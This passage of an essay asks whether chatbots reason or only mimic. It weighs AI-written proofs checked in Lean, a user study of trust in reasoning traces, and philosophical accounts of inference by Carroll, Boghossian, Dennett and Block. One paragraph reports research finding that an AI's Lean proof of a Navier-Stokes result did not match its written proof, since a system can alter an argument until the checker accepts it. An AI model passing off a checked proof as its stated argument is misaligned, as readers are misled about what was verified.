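Reasoning models' better scores on source tests and findings from inside models provide some evidence that chatbots can reason, but the most striking evidence comes from mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls the conjecture a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

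The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with the rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table *A* with *n* rows and *n* columns, they are

$$\det A=\sum_{\pi}\operatorname{sgn}(\pi)\,A_{1\pi(1)}A_{2\pi(2)}\cdots A_{n\pi(n)} \qquad \operatorname{per} A=\sum_{\pi}A_{1\pi(1)}A_{2\pi(2)}\cdots A_{n\pi(n)}$$

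Each π is a way of picking one entry from every row so that no two share a column, and sgn(π) is either 1 or −1. Both formulas multiply the picked entries and add up the products, but the determinant gives some products a minus sign. Dropping the signs looks like a simplification, yet it makes the problem far harder. The number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows only like a fixed power of *n*. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least

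$$2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$$

operations, where Ω means "at least some constant times". Any fixed power $n^k$ equals $2^{k\log n}$, and $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually outgrows $k\log n$ however large *k* is, so no fixed power of *n* is enough. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which leads to the same conclusion. According to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's argument splits into two cases. One relies on the rank of matrices and the other on diagonalisation, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list.

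Both proofs come with a version in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. The models can't have copied the proof from their training data, because nobody had found one in almost fifty years. One invalid step can ruin an argument this long, so if every step passes, it is hard to deny that the system that wrote it can sustain a long chain of valid inference.

The mathematical record also shows how unreliable the ability is. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, but Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, noted that the company's AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. Models also sometimes produce text that only looks like a proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, observed that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction so far, whereas several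 without one had.

One of the October manuscripts combines valid inference with bad citations. Its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately, has a Lean certificate. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes her complaint that "the citations are often irrelevant and confusing". Citing mathematics papers is a different task from judging news sites, but at least in this case, poor citations can't be evidence that the system couldn't draw conclusions.

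### What a certificate vouches for

In reply, Kambhampati and colleagues, who hold the mimicry view, argue that trust should come from verifying the solution itself, since a correct solution can follow an invalid trace, as in the mazes. Lean does this by checking the proof, but it doesn't check the text that the model wrote while working toward it.

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati hypothesizes that the models instead perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. In his account, they have absorbed many examples of what the steps of an argument look like, and they combine these into a plausible result that something else can verify. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a proof is either correct or not, which gives training a clear signal.

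Even when a certificate comes with a written proof, Lean may have checked a different one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They found that the formal proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Lean accepts any valid proof of the stated theorem, so an AI system translating a faulty argument into Lean can change the argument until it passes.

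All this is a good argument against treating the proofs as a reason to trust reasoning traces. It is a weaker one against the claim that models can infer, because a formal proof consists of inferences, and the model wrote them. Lean could deserve the credit, since a poor reasoner might assemble a good proof if a checker rejected every bad step, but a checker doesn't seem to be necessary. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, another famous open problem in mathematics. When Quanta asked whether something like Lean had verified its work, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed the idea and replied that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the model's trace, so outsiders can't see how the model reached its solution.

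In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) also deny that the October manuscripts were a leap in machine reasoning, but for a different reason. They argue that a theorem should be believed only once mathematicians have read, criticised and absorbed its proof. This claim is about how a community comes to know something, so it could be true even if every step in the manuscripts is valid.

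A bigger problem for the unreliable-reasoning view is that proofs are very different from news. We can learn little about what GPT-4o could do in July 2025 from systems built in late 2026, although the inference it missed was far shorter than the proofs. Nothing like Lean can check claims about a disputed missile strike, either during training or while a chatbot writes its answer. Both views can therefore explain why models do well in mathematics and badly with sources. Models may have a general ability that is reliable only where something checks it, or they may imitate well only where training has had a clear signal. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta that people want the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust the models even where no one can verify the results.

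### What would count against the view

A defender of this view can always attribute a failure to poor performance rather than a missing ability. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Apple researchers, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed once problems passed a certain level of complexity. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, blamed artefacts of the experiment and called the collapse an "agentic gap". Bubeck blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Either explanation may be right, but if every failure can be explained away, no failure can count as evidence that the ability is missing.

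Firestone's examples suggest a way to test the excuse, by identifying the suspected obstacle, removing it and seeing whether the failure remains. Psychologists who suspected that infants' hands were the problem tested them without requiring them to use their hands, and found the knowledge. Researchers removed an obstacle for Nim by teaching him to sign, but the failure remained. Firestone also discusses a machine failure that he doesn't excuse. Nine image-recognition networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but stayed at or near chance in telling whether two shapes were the same. People find the second task trivial, so human limitations can't explain the difference between people and networks. A restricted choice of labels can't either, since both had the same two options. Firestone concluded that the difference was probably deep.

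A defender of this view should likewise say in advance which obstacle caused a chatbot's failure, and then remove it. Suppose a tester puts good articles among the search results, labels each result with its publisher, asks the model to consider the publishers, and counts only the claims and links that the model itself wrote. If the model still relied on Pravda about as often as before, few of the ordinary explanations would be left, and the view would be very hard to defend. The view would also be weaker if models avoided Pravda but relied on an invented outlet that the prompt had just described as a propaganda site. That would suggest that they had learned to associate a famous name with a warning and weren't drawing a conclusion from a premise.

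However, the help in the prompt must not include the conclusion. If the prompt reads "Pravda is unreliable, so find another source", the tester has made the inference, and a good answer shows only that the model follows instructions.

A partial improvement is harder to interpret. In the research on characters' mental states, interventions recovered only some of the missing performance. The remaining gap might have a cause that nobody has removed yet, or it might be a real lack of ability. Defenders of this view can reasonably suspect a hidden cause, but they shouldn't count the unexplained failures in the models' favour until they can say what the cause is and how to remove it.

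## Whether words such as "knows" and "reasons" should be used of chatbots

Freuden and colleagues put quotation marks around "know" when they wrote that current models "know" Pravda is a disinformation ring. Elsewhere in the same post they use such words without the marks, writing that o3 "ostensibly knows" what the network is, that GPT-4o "got fooled" by an article about missiles, and that chatbots "unthinkingly repeat propaganda".

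The argument that GPT-4o "can't put two and two together" depends on the word "knows". If GPT-4o knew in the ordinary sense that Pravda was unreliable, it had a premise and failed to use it, which is a failure of reasoning. If the marks mean only that GPT-4o can produce the sentence "Pravda is unreliable", it may have had no premise to reason from, and the complaint is odd. Someone who holds the mimicry view can take the marks seriously, but then the missing conclusion is no longer separate evidence that the model can't infer. People who think chatbots reason unreliably can't rely on the word either, because a correct answer to a question about Pravda doesn't show that the same information was available when GPT-4o wrote about missiles.

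### Wishful names

AI researchers argued about such words long before chatbots. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained about colleagues who gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to show, and is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott suggested renaming the loop "G0034" and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. Melanie Mitchell later used McDermott's phrase for one of the common fallacies in thinking about AI, according to *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a short note on her essay.

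His remedy doesn't apply neatly to language models. Training sets their parameters and no programmer names them, so there is no loop called "UNDERSTAND" to rename. Companies do name the output, though, and Anthropic's guide for developers calls the text before an answer "thinking". Kambhampati and colleagues more or less follow his remedy when they call this text "intermediate tokens" or a "derivational trace" instead.

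They object to "thinking" in particular, though not to every metaphor, because people use these models for problems whose answers they can't check, and may then treat human-sounding text as a reason to believe the answer. They report DeepSeek's defence that showing the traces makes a model more transparent to its users. That is a reason to show the text, but not to call it "thinking", and it is of little use to companies that show only a summary.

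### Shanahan on "knows"

Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London has contributed most to the philosophical case for caution. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagined Alice asking Bob which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob replies that he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks BOT, a question-answering program with a language model at its core, and gets the same answer. Alice might reasonably remark that both Bob and BOT knew.

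But Bob understands that a person asked him, and he has some idea of what she wants to know. He could also look the answer up, ask an expert or argue the point. The language model inside BOT only predicts how text is likely to continue. Shanahan argued that Alice has really asked it which words are likely to follow her question, given the statistics of human writing. "Burundi" happens to be a good answer to that question too. To show that these are different kinds of knowledge, he pointed out that a model might "know" that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but it makes no sense to say that it knows that twinkle twinkle little.

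When Shanahan writes that language models don't literally have beliefs, he is making a claim about how to use words. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that "belief" isn't always the appropriate word for what a chatbot writes, even where it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing. He rejects some readers' interpretation that chatbots can't have beliefs because they are just next-word predictors. His standard case of belief is someone who walks over to a pot, looks to see whether it is full of water, and reports back. The closer a system comes to doing this, the less cautious we need to be in using the word. A bare language model is furthest away, an ordinary chatbot is a little closer, and systems that can retrieve web pages or control a robot are closer still.

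The July test suggests that web search does less to justify saying ChatGPT "believes" things than this ranking implies. GPT-4o searched, found propaganda, and changed what it wrote. That is roughly the pattern Shanahan had in mind, but his 2022 paper also required the ability to update beliefs "appropriately in the light of evidence". A chatbot that adopts whatever a search returns doesn't meet that condition, so justifying the word seems to require that the chatbot judge its sources as well as have access to the web.

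Shanahan found it harder to settle whether a chatbot "reasons" than whether it has beliefs, because the rules of logic work whatever the premises are about. He worried about whether its reasoning could be trusted. In a theorem prover, each step of the computation corresponds to a valid step of inference. A language model that completes a pattern may produce the same argument, but nothing guarantees that its next argument will be valid. It could therefore be right to say that a chatbot reasoned well from the pages in front of it, even if it would be wrong to say that it knows what happened in Sumy.

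Shanahan and two co-authors have also proposed a way to keep the human words by treating a chatbot as playing a part. "Knows" then describes the character, much as a theatregoer can say that Hamlet knows who killed his father without meaning that the actor knows. This fits the July answers fairly well. GPT-4o played an expert on disinformation when asked about Pravda and a defence correspondent when asked about missiles, and the correspondent needn't have known what the expert knew. But the account leaves open what the system behind the characters can do. If a model playing a mathematician writes a valid proof, it has done some mathematics, which an actor in the same role doesn't have to do.

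### Habits among researchers

In the 2024 journal version of *Talking about Large Language Models*, Shanahan warns that human terms can mislead developers as well as users about what a system can do. Lujain Ibrahim of Oxford and Myra Cheng of Stanford have since measured how common such language is among specialists. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025), they took sentences about a system *x*, hid the word for the system, and had an older language model estimate which pronoun belonged in the gap. The score for a sentence *s* is

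$$A(s_x)=\log\frac{P(\text{he})+P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

An abstract counted as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above zero, meaning that a human pronoun fits better than "it". Among 158,847 computer science abstracts, the share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. For papers that mention language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. The measure is crude, since a long abstract is more likely to contain one such sentence, and some high scores come from verbs that are now routine in papers about models.

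Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned about the assumptions behind such words than the words themselves. Thinking of models as if they were people has often been useful. It helped inspire the technique of asking a model to work step by step, which improved its answers. But it also encouraged the idea that a model must reason in words, although some researchers have had success with models that carry their internal numerical state forward without turning it into text. Ibrahim and Cheng don't want to ban human comparisons, and describe their position as "both-and".

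A similar assumption could mislead a tester in the Pravda case. A person who can explain what a propaganda network is would probably be wary when reading one of its articles. A tester who expects the same of a chatbot may ask it about the network once and do no further testing.

### Do traces make people accept wrong answers?

Kambhampati and colleagues support their objection to "thinking" with an experiment by their own group. They write that people who saw traces or summaries were more likely to accept incorrect answers than people who saw only the answer, but the experiment's figures don't show this.

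In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high school graduates online and assigned 25 to each of five conditions. Each person judged whether DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered eight science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four answers were right and four wrong. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers chose problems that most participants couldn't solve, so that participants would have to rely on whatever came with the answer.

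| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Answer and full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

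People who saw full traces accepted more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation, and almost exactly as many of the wrong ones. People who saw summaries accepted slightly fewer wrong ones. The last column shows what Palod and colleagues call false trust, which was highest among people who saw no explanation.

The experiment was too small to rule out some harm. Treating every judgement as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of full traces on how often people accepted wrong answers runs from about 14 percentage points lower to 14 points higher. For right answers, it runs from about 2 to 28 points higher. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that traces helped people recognise right answers, and no evidence that they made people worse at rejecting wrong ones.

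In their statistical models, Palod and colleagues compared each condition with the one that gave arguments on both sides. People who saw only an argument in favour had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer (95% interval 1.11 to 2.70). The ratio was 1.40 (0.90 to 2.19) for full traces and 1.17 (0.76 to 1.82) for summaries, and both could easily be due to chance. These results support showing people the arguments against an answer more than they support hiding traces from them.

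Another of its results is closer to what Kambhampati and colleagues fear. When participants reported that a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they reported that it hadn't helped, they accepted 35.6% of the answers and judged 66.7% correctly. People may well take a trace they can follow as a sign that the answer is right, or they may have made up their minds about the answer first and rated the trace accordingly. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), another user study, similarly reports that people's trust in a model depended mostly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when the reasoning it showed them contained errors.

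None of this tests the effect of the word "thinking". Palod and colleagues varied the text that people saw, but their questionnaire used the phrase "AI reasoning" for every kind of explanation. To find out whether the name does harm, researchers would have to show everyone the same trace, headed "thinking" for half of them and "text written before the answer" for the rest.

### The case for mental words

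Other philosophers would use these words of chatbots without quotation marks. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that systems like ChatGPT are full cognitive agents with beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They reject arguments of the form "it's just an X", which start from low-level facts about how the system computes. Similarly, saying of a person that "it's just cells firing" doesn't show that the person has no beliefs.

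According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), which is critical of the book, Cappelen and Dever think observers make sense of a chatbot by attributing a whole set of attitudes and abilities to it together. In the July test, the reasoning might be that GPT-4o answered the question about Pravda, so it understood the question, so it knew the answer. McDermott would presumably reply that "answered" is already a wishful name. A speaking clock also answers a question, and nobody concludes that it knows the time. The natural defence is that a chatbot does a great deal else that fits the description of something that understands and knows, whereas a clock does very little. That defence depends on how well the rest of the chatbot's behaviour fits, and citing Pravda does not fit that description well.

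It is possible to measure this kind of fit. Suppose a model has to assess patients who may have chronic kidney disease. One prompt asks how probable the disease is, another asks whether to test the patient, and a third offers a bet on the result. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 such prompts to nine models for each of 500 patients. They did the same for 500 situations in Werewolf, a game in which players have to work out who is lying, and for 500 forecasts of results in social science experiments. They wanted to know whether a single number *z* between 0 and 1, different for each case, could account for all 16 replies. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

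$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z),\qquad \beta_j>0$$

Here $a_j=1$ means that the model answers yes to prompt *j*, and logit(*p*) is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The researchers estimated $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ separately for each prompt. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a higher *z* always makes a yes more likely, as one would expect if *z* were the strength of a belief that the patient is ill. The researchers inferred *z* from some of the replies and used it to predict the others.

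For the most capable models this worked well. The predictions typically put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They remained accurate for subjects and kinds of prompt that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula. Weaker models were less predictable and less consistent. For example, a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise is worth taking whenever the probability of illness is above one third. A model should therefore treat it like an instruction to act above that probability, but weaker models often bet only at higher probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder use to illustrate this, hardly did so.

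The best argument for using mental words is that one number, naturally called a degree of belief, replaces a long list of prompts and replies and predicts new ones. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that the models believe anything. But the sceptic would then need an equally short way to predict what the models will do.

The argument also gives a reason to be careful with "knew" in the Pravda case. We expect someone who knows that a site publishes propaganda to avoid it or at least warn others about it, and GPT-4o did neither on most of the seven prompts. Smolin and Wilder's prompts also all mentioned the subject of the belief, whether it was a disease, a werewolf or an experiment, so they didn't test whether a judgement affects an answer when the question doesn't mention its subject. So "believes" may describe a capable model's medical decisions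 well, but "knows", at least without "when asked", was a poor guide to how GPT-4o handled sources.

*Reflecting on Language and Cognition in Large Language Models* replaces the question of whether models have "real" understanding with the question of when people can reasonably think of them as having it. On that approach, we should expect mixed verdicts like this one.

Refusing to use mental words isn't neutral either, because substitutes such as "mimicry", "parrot" and "regurgitation" are borrowed from animals and also imply something about what happens inside the machine. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs do not understand anything" as opposite errors. It says people believe the first because they mistake fluent text for evidence of a mind, and the second because they think next-word prediction proves there is no understanding.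 A flat denial can also leave out useful information. A model wrote the proof of VP ≠ VNP one token at a time, but someone who knew only that would not know that its steps follow from one another.

### Rewriting the sentence

If the dispute is mainly about wording, plainer descriptions should remove much of it. For example, "The chatbot knew the site was propaganda but cited it" could be replaced with two sentences about what the chatbot did. GPT-4o described the Pravda network as a disinformation operation when asked about it by name. When asked how well ATACMS missiles had worked in Ukraine, it searched the web, wrote that Russian air defences had made them ineffective, and linked to a page from the network.

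| Original wording | What a tester can record | What the wording adds |
|---|---|---|
| "The chatbot" | Two answers from GPT-4o, perhaps in separate conversations | A single speaker gave both answers |
| "knew the site was propaganda" | A description of the network, in reply to a question about it | GPT-4o had this information available when it wrote about missiles, and had connected it with this page |
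| "but" | Nothing | The information should have changed the answer |
| "cited it" | A claim from the page, and a link to the page | GPT-4o selected the page as support |

Even the phrase "the chatbot" implies some consistency between conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate stretches of reasoning about the same case, and asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the replies depended on which stretch of reasoning came before. What a model says about Pravda in one conversation is therefore an imperfect guide to what it would say in another.

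The accusation in the sentence comes entirely from the word "but", which implies that one thing should have prevented the other. Nothing in the record corresponds to that implication.

The plain version has drawbacks. It is more than four times as long, and Shanahan himself finds it easier to say that ChatGPT thinks something than to describe which strings its weights make likely. It also covers only the prompts that someone tried, whereas "knew" leads readers to expect that GPT-4o will describe Pravda the same way if the question is reworded or asked in German. A tester can check this, and if the description stays the same, "knew" is a fair summary of a lot of evidence. The plain version also seems to lose the criticism, but that is easy to restore. People can fault an answer for passing on propaganda without a warning, just as they can fault a smoke alarm for staying silent without claiming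 that it knew about the fire.

Nothing is lost by dropping the question of whether GPT-4o *really* knew, because no further observation of the two answers would settle it. One can still ask, without using the word "knew", whether the information GPT-4o can recite about Pravda affects its choice of links. Imagine a second copy of GPT-4o that never saw any text describing Pravda as a disinformation network, but is otherwise the same. If both copies cited the network equally often when asked about missiles, the information would be making no difference. If the original cited it less often, the information would be affecting its choice of links, and one could ask how.

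A chatbot might use something like an inference to judge from a page's publisher how far to rely on it. Or training might just have made the name "Pravda" less likely to appear in its answers. Plain words can describe both possibilities, so which one is correct doesn't depend on wording. People could still disagree about which processes should be called "inference". Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the wider dispute over these systems to old disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

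## What it takes to draw a conclusion from a premise

Someone can accept every premise of an argument and still not draw the conclusion. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a humorous dialogue published in the journal *Mind* in 1895, illustrates this. Achilles tries to get the Tortoise to accept a short argument from Euclid. The premises are (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion is (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other.

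The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet that Z follows, and it challenges Achilles to use logic to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees once Achilles has written C in his notebook, but then asks why it must accept Z, given A, B and C. Achilles has to add D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on. Months later he is still writing, with over a thousand steps recorded and millions to come. According to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, nobody replied to the piece in Carroll's lifetime. Philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

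The Pravda case has the same form. Let A be "claims from unreliable outlets need support from another source", B "this claim about missiles comes from an unreliable outlet", and Z "this claim needs support from another source". A model could write A and B in its reasoning trace and then repeat the claim anyway. A developer might respond by adding C to the model's instructions as a rule. The rule may well help, but it is one more sentence in the text the model reads. The model could copy it word for word and still repeat the claim, because adding a sentence to the premises is not the same as drawing a conclusion from them.

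So when Z is missing, the model need not lack any information.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

*What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) offers one account of what the step is, if it isn't another premise. Paul Boghossian, a philosopher at New York University, holds that inference must meet what he calls the Taking Condition, which means that the thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. In his example, someone wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so she concludes that they are wet and chooses her shoes accordingly.

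The condition is meant to separate inference from association. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, imagines a depressed man who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", then thinks of all the suffering in the world. The second thought depends on what the first is about, but he hasn't concluded it from the first. On the mimicry view, a chatbot's remark that Pravda is unreliable is rather like that second thought, because it tends to follow the name "Pravda" without being a conclusion.

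Boghossian's full standard for inference excludes all chatbots. He thinks an inference must be something the thinker can be held responsible for, and he rules out "machine inferences" because people hold a machine's designers or users responsible instead. Even a chatbot that handled every source perfectly would fail this standard, as would the model that proved VP ≠ VNP. Boghossian says he has picked out the notion of inference that matters for judging people's rationality, and he allows that a weaker notion may fit machines. His full standard therefore can't be used to tell a good chatbot answer about missiles from a bad one.

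The Taking Condition has problems even without the part about responsibility. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, object that it seems to require every reasoner to have the concept of a reason, or of support, which young children and animals may lack. Boghossian replies that children probably grasp "follows from" at around three or four. The objection matters less for chatbots, which easily write about evidence and support. For them, the difficulty is whether writing "this supports that" amounts to taking one thing to support the other.

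Carroll's regress is a more serious worry. Suppose a detective infers from fingerprints on a weapon that the butler did it. If taking the fingerprints to support this conclusion is a further belief, it seems to be another premise, like Carroll's C, and the detective needs something else to reach the conclusion. She would also need a reason for the further belief, which presumably requires another inference. Boghossian answers that taking is more like an intuition than an ordinary belief, and that it can guide a thinker directly. A tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left doesn't have to infer anything when it does. McHugh and Way still find it unclear how an intuition leads someone to a conclusion without serving as an extra premise. Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian's paper, thought it better to drop the taking condition, and Smithies argues in *Inference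 Without the Taking Condition* that we can understand inference without it.

One case from this debate bears directly on chatbots. Someone infers from her horoscope that she will pass a test, even though she judges that horoscopes are no evidence about tests. McHugh and Way call this "inferential akrasia", after the Greek word for acting against one's own judgement. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) argues that a theory of inference should be tested by whether it explains what is wrong with such a person, rather than by the Taking Condition.

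A model that calls Pravda unreliable and then asserts what a Pravda page claims seems to be in this person's position. Philosophers disagree about whether the position is impossible or only very irrational. If it is impossible, then either the model didn't infer the claim from the page (perhaps it just copied it), or it didn't hold that judgement of Pravda when it asserted the claim. If it is only irrational, the model may have made a bad inference, which is still an inference. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) points out that a teacher who marks a student's inference as incorrect doesn't conclude that the student made none.

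### Could it all be association?

Gottlieb and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language models, if they think at all, probably only associate. They distinguish association from inference by what can change each one. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, will feel queasy when she smells it. Telling her that the fish had been poisoned, and that lutefisk itself is harmless, won't help much. An association weakens when the two things repeatedly occur apart (extinction) or when one of them is paired with something of the opposite value (counterconditioning). An inference can also change in response to a reason.

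The paper then discusses ways of changing a model. Further training on text resembles extinction. If a model has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously", training it on enough ordinary sentences will remove that association. Training on people's ratings resembles counterconditioning. The paper doesn't pursue adjusting the randomness of a model's output, because that doesn't target any particular step in the model's thinking.

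If a user tells a chatbot that Baltimore isn't in Texas, the chatbot has a reason to stop calling Baltimore the capital of Texas, and it may well stop. Gottlieb and colleagues deny that it would be responding to that reason, a conclusion that is hard to accept. They argue that a model's beliefs, if it has any, would be stored in its parameters, which don't change during a conversation, so the model can't acquire the belief it would have to act on.

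But their definition of thoughts includes passing judgements as well as standing beliefs. A driver who hears on the radio that a road is closed can take another route for that reason, even if she has forgotten the closure by evening. Similarly, a state that lasts for only one answer could be enough to keep a chatbot from relying on a page. They also grant that learning within a prompt doesn't look much like association. A model shown that 1 goes to 3, 2 to 5 and 3 to 7 can work out that 4 goes to 9.

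The line between association and inference may not be sharp. Gottlieb and colleagues describe two theories that draw it in different places. For Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, inference requires a built-in rule that works on the structure of thoughts, regardless of their content. A mind can have such a rule but seldom follow it because other things interfere. Defenders of the unreliable-reasoning view say this about chatbots. Cameron Buckner treats inference as a refined form of association. Some lions in Tanzania's Selous reserve have learned that a giraffe, normally dangerous, is safe to attack when it is stuck in a sandy riverbed. For Buckner, a lioness who recognises a new situation as one of these has made an inference without following a formal rule. A chatbot that treated an unfamiliar site with caution because it resembled known propaganda outlets might be making an inference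 on Buckner's account, but not on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's.

### When behaviour is enough

All these theories concern what happens inside a thinker, whereas *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) starts from how we predict a thing's behaviour from the outside. We can predict what something will do from physics, or from how it was designed, as we do with an alarm clock. We can also take what Dennett calls the intentional stance. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense. This theory of belief also covers inference, since a rational agent draws the conclusions that matter to what it is doing.

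We can't predict anything by attributing beliefs to a system if we choose them to fit behaviour we already know about. Dennett gives the example of a lectern that stays put because it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. He dismisses this explanation because we already knew what the lectern would do and made up the beliefs to fit. The same objection applies if we adjust our explanation of GPT-4o after every answer, supposing that it believed the Pravda network was unreliable when it avoided the network, and had stopped caring when it didn't.

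When the stance is used properly, it can fail. GPT-4o's answer about missiles doesn't fit a rational agent that distrusts Pravda and wants to inform the user, so we have to drop the belief or the desire, or assume that GPT-4o is less rational. Dennett thinks that when people seem to contradict themselves, there may be no fact about exactly which of the candidate beliefs they hold. He can say this about people because the stance works so well on them the rest of the time. To say the same of GPT-4o, he would first have to show that the stance usually works that well on a chatbot. In Smolin and Wilder's medical prompts, one number predicted many different replies, which is roughly the kind of evidence he would ask for.

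Dennett's standard also depends on what is inside a system. A thermostat has so few states that the same device could control a water tank or the speed of a train. As engineers give it more ways to sense its surroundings and more things to do, each belief-like state has more uses, including as a premise for further reasoning. Only a complicated system could use its states in all these ways. *Language and Thought* (2025) applies a similar standard to language models. It credits them with general reasoning because they regularly make reasonably good inferences across many subjects, but only if they do more than memorise.

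### A machine that looks everything up

An example from another philosopher, Ned Block, shows why that condition is needed. In his *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), a team of programmers lists every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a user types a sentence A, a machine searches the list for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the user then types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B, C and types its fourth sentence. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it could hold any conversation as well as Aunt Bertha.

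Block's machine could call Pravda unreliable when asked and then give an excellent answer about missiles, with good sources and a warning about bad ones, but its programmers would have done all the judging when they wrote its list of replies. Block also describes a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant chess is theirs. A chatbot can similarly borrow good citations from a search engine's ranking or from an article whose author had already weighed the sources.

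One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block assumes there are roughly $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation might contain a hundred of them. That makes $(10^{15})^{100}=10^{1500}$ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be conceivable, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Dennett, who raised this objection, preferred to say that intelligence is the ability to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. Block replied that this concedes his point, since it makes intelligence depend partly on how the replies are produced.

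Block seems right about the concept, and Dennett seems right about any machine that people will meet in practice. No real chatbot can store a reply for every conversation, so looking up replies can't explain all of a chatbot's behaviour. It could still explain much of what a chatbot says on familiar subjects, such as the Pravda network or the Bucha massacre.

Block asks only that the processing have a certain "richness", and doesn't say what kind would be good enough. He insists that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours, so a chatbot can't fail his standard just because it doesn't work like a brain.

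### A standard that experiments can use

Boghossian holds that drawing a conclusion from a premise requires accepting the conclusion because of the premise, not just thinking one after the other. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) makes a similar point about knowledge. A student who ignored the teacher's sound explanation but gives the right answer doesn't know it because of that explanation. The paper argues that language models often have this fault, as when they diagnose a problem correctly but the diagnosis doesn't lead to a working fix.

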